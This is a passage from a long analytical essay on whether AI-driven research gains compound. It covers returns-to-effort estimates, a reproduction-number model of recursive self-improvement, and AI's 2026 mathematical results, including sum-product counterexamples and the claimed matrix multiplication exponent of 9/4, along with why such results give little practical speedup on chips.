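Better statistics can't easily repair a poor measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues suggest a minimum test of whether including the effort data explains the record of progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. They report that the available measures often fail this test. When effort and efficiency both rise fairly smoothly, the data contain little information about how one affects the other, so failing the test doesn't mean that research is useless.

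Cunningham and colleagues use a broader measure of research effort. They count researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. The spending shares are mostly secret, but the number of researchers and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the team assumes that total effort has too. By one well-known estimate, the efficiency of training algorithms has also tripled every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives a return to research of 1, the boundary between gains that compound and gains that fade.

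That result is imprecise because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates as low as 1.5-fold a year, for small models, and as high as tenfold a year, for all software improvements combined. With the same yearly tripling of effort, the return would be about 0.4 at the low estimate and about 2.1 at the high one.

### Harder ideas and faster growth

A common objection to the idea of an explosion is that discoveries become harder to make as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In every case, the number of researchers had risen substantially and their productivity had fallen sharply. The best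 example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher now contributes less than one eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

These findings may still understate the uncertainty, since Bloom and colleagues could study only cases with usable data. For instance, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't work out whose research to count because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall.

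Even if ideas get harder to find in every field, gains may still compound. An equation from the economist Charles Jones, one of the paper's co-authors, shows why. It sets the growth rate of a technology A equal to

θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how well researchers add to one another's work at any given time, and it is below 1 if they tend to duplicate it. The returns parameter r is λ divided by β.

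Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, whether r is 0.7, 1.2 or any other finite positive number. So Bloom and colleagues' central finding, that ideas are getting harder to find, doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. To determine that, you need to know how much harder ideas get relative to how much the technology improves.

Moore's Law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its r appears to be well above 1. If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, it doubled some 22 times. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Forethought cites separate estimates of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. It warns that both are probably somewhat too high, because manufacturers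 also improved through practice and larger factories. For the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which suggests an r below 1.

An r of 5 didn't cause an explosion in chipmaking because denser chips didn't add researchers. Companies had to hire and train them, and their number grew by only about 7% a year. If AI did all the research on AI software, every improvement would add directly to the research workforce. In the model, the pace of progress would change at that point, even if ideas kept getting harder to find as before.

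### From one model to the next

In the simple model, a gain in software becomes a gain in research immediately. A real company has to test an improvement, combine it with others and often train a new model before its research benefits. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates these steps. He treats the AI, the human researchers, the chips and the testing procedures as a single system and describes it with four quantities:

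- *Feedback strength* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Transfer* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and training and reaches the successor system.
- *Rising difficulty* is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability increases.
- *Cycle time* is how long an improvement takes to come back as greater research ability.

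Multiplying feedback strength by transfer and dividing by rising difficulty gives a "reproduction number", which works like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

The simple model is a special case of this framework. When AI does all the research and every gain reaches the next system, feedback strength and transfer both equal 1, difficulty rises at the rate 1/r, and the reproduction number equals r. But if r is 1.2 and only 70% of each gain reaches the next system, the reproduction number is 0.84 and the gains fade. Gains can therefore fade even when r is above 1 if a company's testing or training can't keep up with its discoveries.

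Cycle time limits how fast gains can compound. However many researchers a company adds, a small gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.06 and a six-month cycle, the gain would take at least six years to double, so a company could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Doublings can still get shorter when the cycle time is fixed, but efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time the way it does in the simple model at r = 1.2. Forethought thinks the cycles might get shorter too, because more efficient algorithms would speed up experiments and training runs.

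Burtsev ran several scenarios with a six-month cycle. Without feedback, AI reaches the first threshold (broad competence) after 24 years and the second (much greater ability) after 96. In one scenario, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back to roughly 0.75 by the first threshold. Even this brief and slight amplification shortens the times to about 13 and 25 years. In another, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still brings the second threshold forward by 22 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, AI crosses both thresholds within five years, less than six months apart.

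Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of AI researchers. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so he chose values that produce different patterns, and none of these dates is a forecast. The scenarios still show that a reproduction number below 1 can make a large difference, and that one above 1 may be temporary. A scientific breakthrough could also start a new period of amplification by opening up easier improvements. In a small example from chess, the efficiency of the leading program, Stockfish, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

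Burtsev's framework also shows why fast progress is poor evidence of compounding. A company can advance quickly by spending more, even if its reproduction number is well below 1. OpenAI, for instance, sped up its work on the Navier–Stokes equations by assigning 10,000 agents to it. To detect compounding, you would have to check whether each gain in research ability was producing a larger gain in the next cycle.

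That measurement has to cover more than one company, because improvements spread. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain compounding alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, companies that shared freely put in 20% less effort but went from the first threshold to the second in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive ones. The parameters are again invented, but people in mathematics and much of computer science normally share in this way by publishing their proofs and code.

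### What the model leaves out

Both models assume that someone can recognise an improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves and found that all these systems depend on some way of judging what counts as better. Systems have improved most where a formal verifier judges the changes and least where a model assesses its own work. An AI that misjudges its changes can put in a great deal of effort without raising S. Almost all the papers study improvement against a fixed standard that people can audit, so they provide little direct evidence about a loop that runs without people.

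Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Treating software as a single number hides this distinction. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, along with mathematics and coding, and open the kind of gap between formal fields and office work that Hilton thought plausible.

The assumption of a fixed supply of chips, by contrast, makes the model too pessimistic in one respect. Companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on more hardware. This economic loop is slower than a software loop because chips and data centres take time to build, but it could keep growth going when software alone would not.

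The model's most important omission is the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas, which more thinking can't replace. The model assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Suppose instead that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling the thinking alone multiplies research effort by only about 1.4, the square root of 2. Gains then compound only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. Forethought halves its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which has the same effect. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra researchers achieve nothing once all the chips are in use. No value of r is then high enough, unless better software also reduces the computing power each test needs.

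## Does each mathematical result make the next one easier?

Mathematical results could make later ones easier to prove in three ways. An AI system could train on computer-checked proofs and become a better prover. It could cite lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) from a shared library instead of proving them again. A method invented for one problem could solve others. There is some evidence for each, but gains compound only if this help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

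### Training on checked proofs

In a training loop, a model writes many attempted proofs of a statement, and a verifier such as Lean rejects the wrong ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce arguments like those that passed. The improved model moves on to harder statements, including some it could not have proved before.

The statements have to be just within the model's reach. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 100,000 attempts yield about 100 proofs to learn from, but if one in a billion succeeds, they will almost certainly yield none. The model also learns little from a statement it proves every time. The loop therefore needs a steady supply of new statements, each a little harder than the last.

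People don't have to write all the training examples by hand. The developers of AlphaGeometry, an earlier system, trained its language model on a large artificial dataset to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram. A separate program then worked out the remaining steps of each proof. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) reports that the system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. That result doesn't show how long repeated rounds of training would keep helping.

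Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a related loop in detail. They are the group, including Terence Tao, that tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Suppose you want a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. AlphaEvolve would tackle it like this:

1. The user writes an evaluator, a program that scores any network by counting its links and subtracting a penalty for forbidden loops.
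2. AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple search programs. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far.
3. The evaluator gives each program the score of the best network it finds.
4. A language model takes some of the higher-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

One slow call to the language model can start a search that goes through millions of networks using little compute. Within a run, each improvement becomes the starting point for the next. But the cycle doesn't retrain the language model, so the model is no better at mathematics after a thousand rounds than it was at the start.

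AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most of the 67 cases, beat it in several and fell short in the rest. The group judged it best at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. It is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Some of the experiments do show one result helping with another. AlphaEvolve did better when it worked on a family of related problems at once, because a program that suited one was often a good start on the rest. It also did better when researchers told it what was possible. One task was to find small Nikodym sets, which are collections of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. On a flat grid of q × q points, AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that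 a set could leave out about q^(3/2), without explaining how. It immediately found much better sets and eventually matched that figure. If q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

### Building on a shared library

Once a lemma is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, later proofs can cite it in a line. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a new construction for a three-dimensional version of the Kakeya problem on finite grids. A second AI system proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The translation worked only because Mathlib already contained every step the proof needed. But in four dimensions the argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

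Kevin Buzzard told a conference in spring 2026 that existing formal libraries have many gaps, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Filling those gaps should make later proofs easier to formalise, and AI has made formalising much faster. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent about 20 work-years formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how to pack spheres, in roughly 500,000 lines. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Better models could explain most of that difference in speed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a fuller library helps.

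Long machine-written proofs may not be very useful to anyone else. Other people can't easily cite a lemma that covers only the case one proof needed, or that relies on definitions used nowhere else. The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

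Reuse can also spread mistakes. The day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, it withdrew three. One contained a sign error that invalidated a construction, and the other two had used that construction. A verifier is more useful when results depend on one another, because a single undetected error can invalidate every result that relies on it. OpenAI's repository listed 300 of the remaining 719 results, or about 42%, as formalised in Lean.

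### From unit distances to sums and products

The best evidence that a technique can spread comes from the unit distance problem. Erdős's square grid corresponds to one simple number field, a number system formed by adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions. OpenAI's model beat the grid with number fields of ever higher degree (the degree of the polynomial). Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and six other mathematicians wrote a short version of the argument for human readers in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

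About a week after OpenAI's announcement, a group that included Bloom and Sawin had disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture concerns how many different sums and products come from pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while the first ten powers of two give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that both counts can't be low for a large set. For a set A with |A| elements, the larger count should grow almost as fast as |A|².

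Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets A for which neither the number of sums nor the number of products exceeds |A|^(2−c), where c is a small fixed number above zero. They started from an old construction that nearly works, which multiplies a run of consecutive whole numbers by a progression such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The run limits the number of sums, and the progression limits the number of products. But the progression grows so fast that the set still has many different sums.

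In a suitable number field of degree d, every number corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space, which gives much more room. The group replaced the run with a box of algebraic integers, the field's counterpart of whole numbers. It replaced the progression with a box of units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The only units among ordinary whole numbers are 1 and −1, but these fields have infinitely many. The set A contains every product of a unit from one box and an algebraic integer from the other.

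Multiplying two units from the box gives a unit from a box only twice as wide. The units therefore generate few new products, and with boxes of the right size the total number of products is at most |A|² divided by 2^d. The elements of A also lie in a moderately sized region, which limits the number of sums. Since d grows in proportion to the logarithm of |A|, dividing by 2^d lowers the exponent of |A| by a fixed amount.

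That amount may be tiny. The group sketched a calculation showing that c is at least 0.00000087. If c were exactly that, |A| would need about 346,000 digits before |A|^(2−c) fell to half of |A|².

OpenAI's counterexample inspired the group to try number fields of high degree, but people supplied nearly all of the proof. The group used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated published result. The final construction needed much less number theory than the unit distance counterexample.

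The same paper also uses the method to give counterexamples in several other number systems. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) extended the approach to related problems, such as counting the results when you multiply two elements of a set and add a third. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that constructions of this kind can't produce counterexamples within a single number field, so the degree of the fields has to keep growing. The method therefore doesn't settle the conjecture for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

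In five months, one technique led to a cluster of results and then to a theorem about its limits. For gains to compound, new techniques would have to be found faster than old ones are exhausted.

### More results from the same computing power?

A direct test would hold the model and its computing budget fixed while the stock of known results grows. You could give the model the same 1,000 open problems three times, with access to the mathematical literature as it stood in January, June and December. You would leave out any problem whose solution was published by December. If the model solved 50, then 60, then 80 problems, the second batch of new results would have helped more than the first. If it solved 50, 60 and 65, the second batch would have helped less.

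The available comparisons change too many things at once to show whether each result makes the next one easier. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking figure. On 30 olympiad-style problems, the January 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think needed about one hundredth of the computing power that the July 2025 version needed for the same score. But the developers had trained a stronger model in the meantime, and they credited technical improvements, not new theorems. The comparison also leaves out the computing power used to train that model.

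For any one model, scores eventually stopped rising with extra computing power, and they levelled off much lower on a set of PhD-level exercises than on the olympiad problems. Feng and colleagues got better results by dividing the work. Their system, Aletheia, has one part that writes a solution, one that looks for flaws and one that revises. With the same underlying model, it scored higher than Deep Think even when Deep Think used more computing power. This is a gain in results per unit of compute, but it compounds only if it makes the next such gain easier to find.

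In the AlphaEvolve study, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but they needed more calls to the language model in total. This doesn't settle whether each result makes the next one easier. OpenAI's August and October releases don't settle it either, since they came from different models working on different lists of problems.

### Does progress depend on people understanding it?

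Many mathematicians doubt that producing proofs faster would speed up mathematics for long. William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* is a standard reference for this view. Moradifam cites Thurston for the idea that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not just on producing formal arguments.

Terence Tao has argued that people who prove a theorem slowly also gain expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). An AI can prove the theorem without producing any of these, and later research may need them. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Tao compared famous problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding area and aren't destinations in themselves. He said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" is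 actively harmful to mathematics, The Indian Express reported.

Tao also signed a declaration with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

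In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, objected that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. But he agreed that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. He got no further with the theorem, but he understood those differences much better when he later met them in lessons.

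One argument against compounding is that without human understanding, the rate of new theorems would fall, because fewer people would know which techniques to carry over or what to ask next. The separate claim that mathematics exists to give people understanding doesn't count against compounding, because it could be true even if AI proved theorems at an ever-increasing rate.

The sum-product result gives some support to the idea that each result makes the next one easier. Bloom and Sawin helped explain the unit distance argument to other mathematicians, then helped adapt it. Formal proofs don't always offer such an explanation. According to The Indian Express, one preprint argued that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, a mathematician could study the paper closely and still not learn the method the computer checked.

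The Harvard summit proposed that universities reward understanding more directly, by giving credit for new questions, conjectures and clear explanations and placing less weight on who proved a result first. It also suggested that departments might, for now, accept job applicants' research statements that don't mention future research.

### Using results that nobody understands

AI systems might not need people to understand a result before they build on it. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs no one person fully understands. Moradifam cites the four-colour theorem, whose proof involves too many computer-checked cases to verify by hand, and the classification of finite simple groups. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argued that what counts as understanding has changed before and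 will change again. He wrote that interpreting an AI proof might take "a village of mathematicians", as interpreting some human proofs already does.

These precedents show that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. You can apply the four-colour theorem to any map if you know what it states. Applying a proof's technique to a new problem is harder, because you have to know why the proof works. To manage without human understanding, AI would have to extract techniques from proofs that no person has studied.

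The October release contains a faint early sign of this. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts relied on a mistaken construction from the third, so AI-written papers were already building on one another.

Stronger evidence would be a well-known problem whose solution depends on an earlier machine-made proof that no mathematician had yet explained. To test whether this happens regularly, researchers could run the same model with and without a library of such proofs. Any improvement from the library would have to come from the AI's own use of it.

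### Running out of problems

A list of unsolved problems can shrink even though infinitely many statements lack a proof, because the list includes only those that people have picked out as worth proving. If a list has 1,000 problems, AI solves 200 a year and people add 50, the list will be empty in less than seven years.

AI may first solve the problems that experts had neglected. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's open problems, and it answered four open questions on its own. Most of the solutions were elementary. Another supposedly open problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for choosing China's olympiad team. Some of the rapid progress of 2026 may similarly have come from clearing a backlog of neglected problems, which can happen only once. The remaining problems will be harder on average, so the same system should solve a smaller share of them.

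AI can help find more unsolved problems to work on. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) used AI agents to search the literature for unsolved problems whose answers a computer could easily check. Experts narrowed the results to 113 problems, nearly all unsolved. Most leading models score under 10% on the set, but two OpenAI models each found three new solutions. The agents made the list much easier to compile, though they collected questions that people had already asked.

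New mathematical questions are easy to produce, but good ones are much rarer. You could endlessly produce new ones by asking for the last digit of the trillionth prime, then of the next prime, and so on. The unit distance problem sounds like a puzzle about dots on a page, but it led mathematicians to a link between plane geometry and number fields that they then used elsewhere. When Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, no verifier could have confirmed that this would happen.

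The value of a new concept can take even longer to judge. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel pointed out to Tao that Copernicus's model of the planets, with circular orbits around the Sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. A system that rewarded accurate predictions would have chosen Ptolemy's model. Training on checked proofs works because each attempt gets a quick and reliable score, but a question or concept may not get one for decades.

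Developers could try a substitute, such as scoring a conjecture by how many other problems on a list become easier if you assume it is true. But someone would still have to decide which problems belong on the list.

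## Do new theorems make AI systems better?

Even if theorems keep leading to more theorems, AI improves only when one of them changes how developers build or run it. Matrix multiplication is the most direct test. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a language model stores most of what it has learned in such grids. Almost all the arithmetic in training and running the model is multiplying these grids by others. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced results that, if they are all correct, settle how far anyone can reduce this work as the grids grow.

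### From eight multiplications to seven

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices computes each entry of the product from a row of the first and a column of the second, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven, by multiplying certain sums and differences of their entries.

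The trick also works when the entries are themselves matrices. You can cut a large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks with seven products instead of eight, and then treat each of those products the same way. If the matrices are n by n and n is 16,384, you can halve them 14 times before you reach single numbers. You need 7^14 multiplications, or about 680 billion, instead of 8^14, or about 4.4 trillion. The count grows as n^2.81 because doubling n multiplies it by 7, which is about 2^2.81.

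The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can match or get arbitrarily close to in running time. It can't be below 2, since writing down the answer takes n² steps. By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had shown that ω is below 2.3755. As Li (2026) recounts in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, more than three decades of further work lowered that bound only in the third decimal place. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reported the last of those improvements in August 2026, using Google DeepMind's program-writing system AlphaEvolve to reach 2.371177.

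OpenAI then released three preprints. The first barely lowered the record exponent, the second lowered it to 2.258 on 24 September, and the third to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The table shows what each exponent would mean for a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix if the number of operations were exactly n^ω. Meta's largest Llama 3 model uses matrices of about this size.

| Result | Exponent | Operations at n = 16,384 |
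|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 4.4 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 680 billion |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 10.3 billion |
| AlphaEvolve record, August 2026 | 2.3712 | 9.8 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.0 billion |

By this calculation, an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 needs about 1,450 times fewer operations than the textbook method and about 3.2 times fewer than the August record.

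### Where 9/4 comes from

Li traces the advance to a problem that Strassen left unsolved in 1987. Strassen was studying a formula made of two small matrix products that share a set of variables. The products seem as if they should merge into one larger product, but the shared variables act like rows in one and columns in the other. To get around this, Strassen threw away part of the formula's structure and obtained an exponent of 2.479. OpenAI's proof shows that if you take many copies of the formula, you can realign the pieces with almost no overhead. Applying the new method to Strassen's formula immediately gives an exponent below 2.322, which beats every record set between 1987 and August 2026.

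To get down to 9/4, OpenAI's model applied the idea to multiplying polynomials. OpenAI's proof doesn't spell out an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) does. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pass multiplies A by the combinations P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable of the polynomials. If you shift the results by the right amounts and add them up, the terms in between cancel, leaving AP₁ at one end of the sum and the last product at the other. After reading off AP₁, you can work out the rest one by one.

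The cancellation also leaves a gap in the middle of the sum, and part of one further product fits into it. So c multiplications yield c + 2 useful results, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. By repeating this in many variables, and for all three dimensions of a matrix product, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The 2 comes from the two extra results, and the 3 from the longer polynomials. With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, just under the August record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 9/4.

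### Checking the two bounds

The upper bound no longer depends on trusting OpenAI. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that works in every number system with ordinary division, along with its own Lean version. It lists seven other papers that simplify or extend the result. Pass also had an AI system, Aristotle, write a Lean version of his argument. Pass says he hasn't checked this version himself. It has about 3,600 lines, compared with about 20,700 in OpenAI's more general code.

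Other theorists are already building on the bound. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026) uses it to work out how many rounds of messages a network of computers needs to multiply two matrices. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses it to recalculate how much computation some logic algorithms need, and notes that the 9/4 preprints haven't been peer-reviewed.

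On 24 November OpenAI published a matching lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. The proof is by contradiction. It starts with networks of simple components that check a list for repeated items. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, you could compress many such networks into one, and repeating this would leave fewer components than the task requires. OpenAI also had to prove that minimum, which may matter more widely.

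The evidence for this bound is thinner. OpenAI published a Lean proof, but accounts of its scope differ. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that it covers only algorithms that never divide, while Kasanmascheff reports that it covers the exponent even when division is allowed. This difference matters little for the exponent in familiar number systems, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help there. Three proof checkers accepted the division-free version in an AI-assisted audit organised by Carlos Toledo. But as of 26 November, The File had searched for a published assessment of the proof by outside mathematicians and found none.

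In *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun (2026) contradicts OpenAI's claim by arguing that ω is 2, the lowest value possible. The conflict shows up in the border rank, which is roughly the number of multiplications needed if the answer only has to be arbitrarily close to correct. For 32 × 32 matrices, Sun puts the border rank at no more than 2,048. OpenAI claims that it is always at least n^(9/4), according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, which is about 2,436 for matrices of this size, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

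Older theorems can't settle the matter. The best general lower bound that Joseph Landsberg and Mateusz Michałek proved in the 2010s is 2,042 at this size, which is six below Sun's figure and so doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's claim has stronger support because a computer has checked the central theorem. A correct Lean proof of that theorem would refute Sun's claim. If Sun is right, the number of operations at n = 16,384 could in principle fall by another factor of 11.

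If OpenAI is right, this part of the loop has ended, because no number of AI mathematicians, however clever, could lower the exponent again. They could still reduce the number of operations for matrices of a particular size. OpenAI's paper also claims a minimum for n × n matrices, which is half of n^(9/4), rounded up. For 4 × 4 matrices that is 12 multiplications or divisions, while the best known method for complex numbers uses 48. But *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) claims that a method from 1976 is already the best possible for 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are single bits.

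The lower bound also applies only to exact answers for arbitrary matrices. AI developers often accept approximate answers, or design models that can skip some of the multiplications.

### Why chips don't run 1,450 times faster

An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, but leaves out the constant factor. If one method takes n³ operations to multiply n × n matrices and another takes 1,000,000 × n^2.25, the second takes fewer only when n^0.75 exceeds a million, which means matrices with more than 100 million rows. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that would be faster only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. His construction needs a huge number of variables and repetitions before it saves more work than it adds.

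Strassen's method has small constants, but AI developers rarely use it because chips have become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can carry out at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but it can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. At n = 16,384, one round of Strassen's method avoids one multiplication of 8,192 × 8,192 blocks, which saves about 1.1 milliseconds. But it also requires adding or subtracting blocks 18 times. Each time, the chip reads two blocks and writes a third, and together these transfers take about 2.2 milliseconds, so the method is slower overall.

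Programmers can hide some of that traffic by merging the additions with other steps, and for matrices with more than about 32,000 rows the method would be faster even without this. But one round saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, and each further round works on smaller blocks, where the additions take a larger share of the time.

Rounding is another obstacle. Many AI systems store numbers in bfloat16, a format in which neighbouring values around 1,000 are 4 apart. The textbook method multiplies the stored numbers directly and can keep its running totals at higher precision. Strassen's method adds entries before multiplying them. If it adds 1 to 1,000 and the sum is rounded back to 1,000, subtracting 1,000 later can't recover the 1. Pass's construction would be worse with ordinary rounded numbers, because it multiplies one of the products by ε, a symbol for a tiny quantity, and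 divides by ε at the end, which would magnify any rounding error. To get exact answers, he has to remove ε by a separate procedure that needs more multiplications.

Chip designers have also built hardware around the textbook method. The fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply small tiles of two matrices and add the results to a running total in a single operation. An algorithm that saves multiplications by using separate additions replaces steps these circuits do very quickly with steps the chip does slowly.

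Dao, Fu and colleagues showed in *FlashAttention* (2022) how much data movement affects computing speed. They reorganised attention, the step in which a language model compares words with one another, so that the chip accessed its main memory less often. In one test, their version did 13% more arithmetic than the standard one but moved about a ninth as much data and ran nearly six times as fast.

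Matrix multiplication also takes up a smaller share of the running time than of the arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2021) measured the training of BERT, an early language model. Matrix multiplication and similar operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. If those operations had taken no time, training would have been about 2.6 times as fast.

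### Fourier transforms and very long numbers

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. The standard fast method takes about N log N operations for N samples. One of OpenAI's October results lowered this to N times log N raised to a power, which Aaronson wrote as 0.9999999999999. For a million samples, that would save about three operations in every ten trillion. In November OpenAI claimed a method that brings the power as close as you like to one half, and a proof that no method of a broad type can go lower. A power of one half would cut the count for the same million samples by a factor of about 4.5 if the constants were equal. Even then, most language models would gain little, because they don't use Fourier transforms in their main calculations.

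In an older example, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved in 2019 that you can multiply two N-digit whole numbers in about N log N steps, which people had suspected since 1971. Their published method uses Fourier transforms in 1,729 dimensions and applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits. The observable universe has far too few atoms to write out such a number, even at one digit per atom.

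An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for two further improvements in October, which Virginia Williams and Josh Alman wrote up. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that these improvements refuted conjectures that had stood for about half a century. One of the improvements is a faster way to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and the new one takes n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that is about 1% fewer steps, before counting overheads.

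### A better multiplication and a better schedule

The results in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) allow a direct comparison between mathematical and practical gains. The AlphaEvolve system found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where two rounds of Strassen's method take 49. Anyone can confirm this exactly by multiplying out the formulas. The new method lowers the exponent for this type of recursion from 2.81 to 2.79. For 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, applying it recursively down to single entries takes about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, but it has the same memory and rounding problems.

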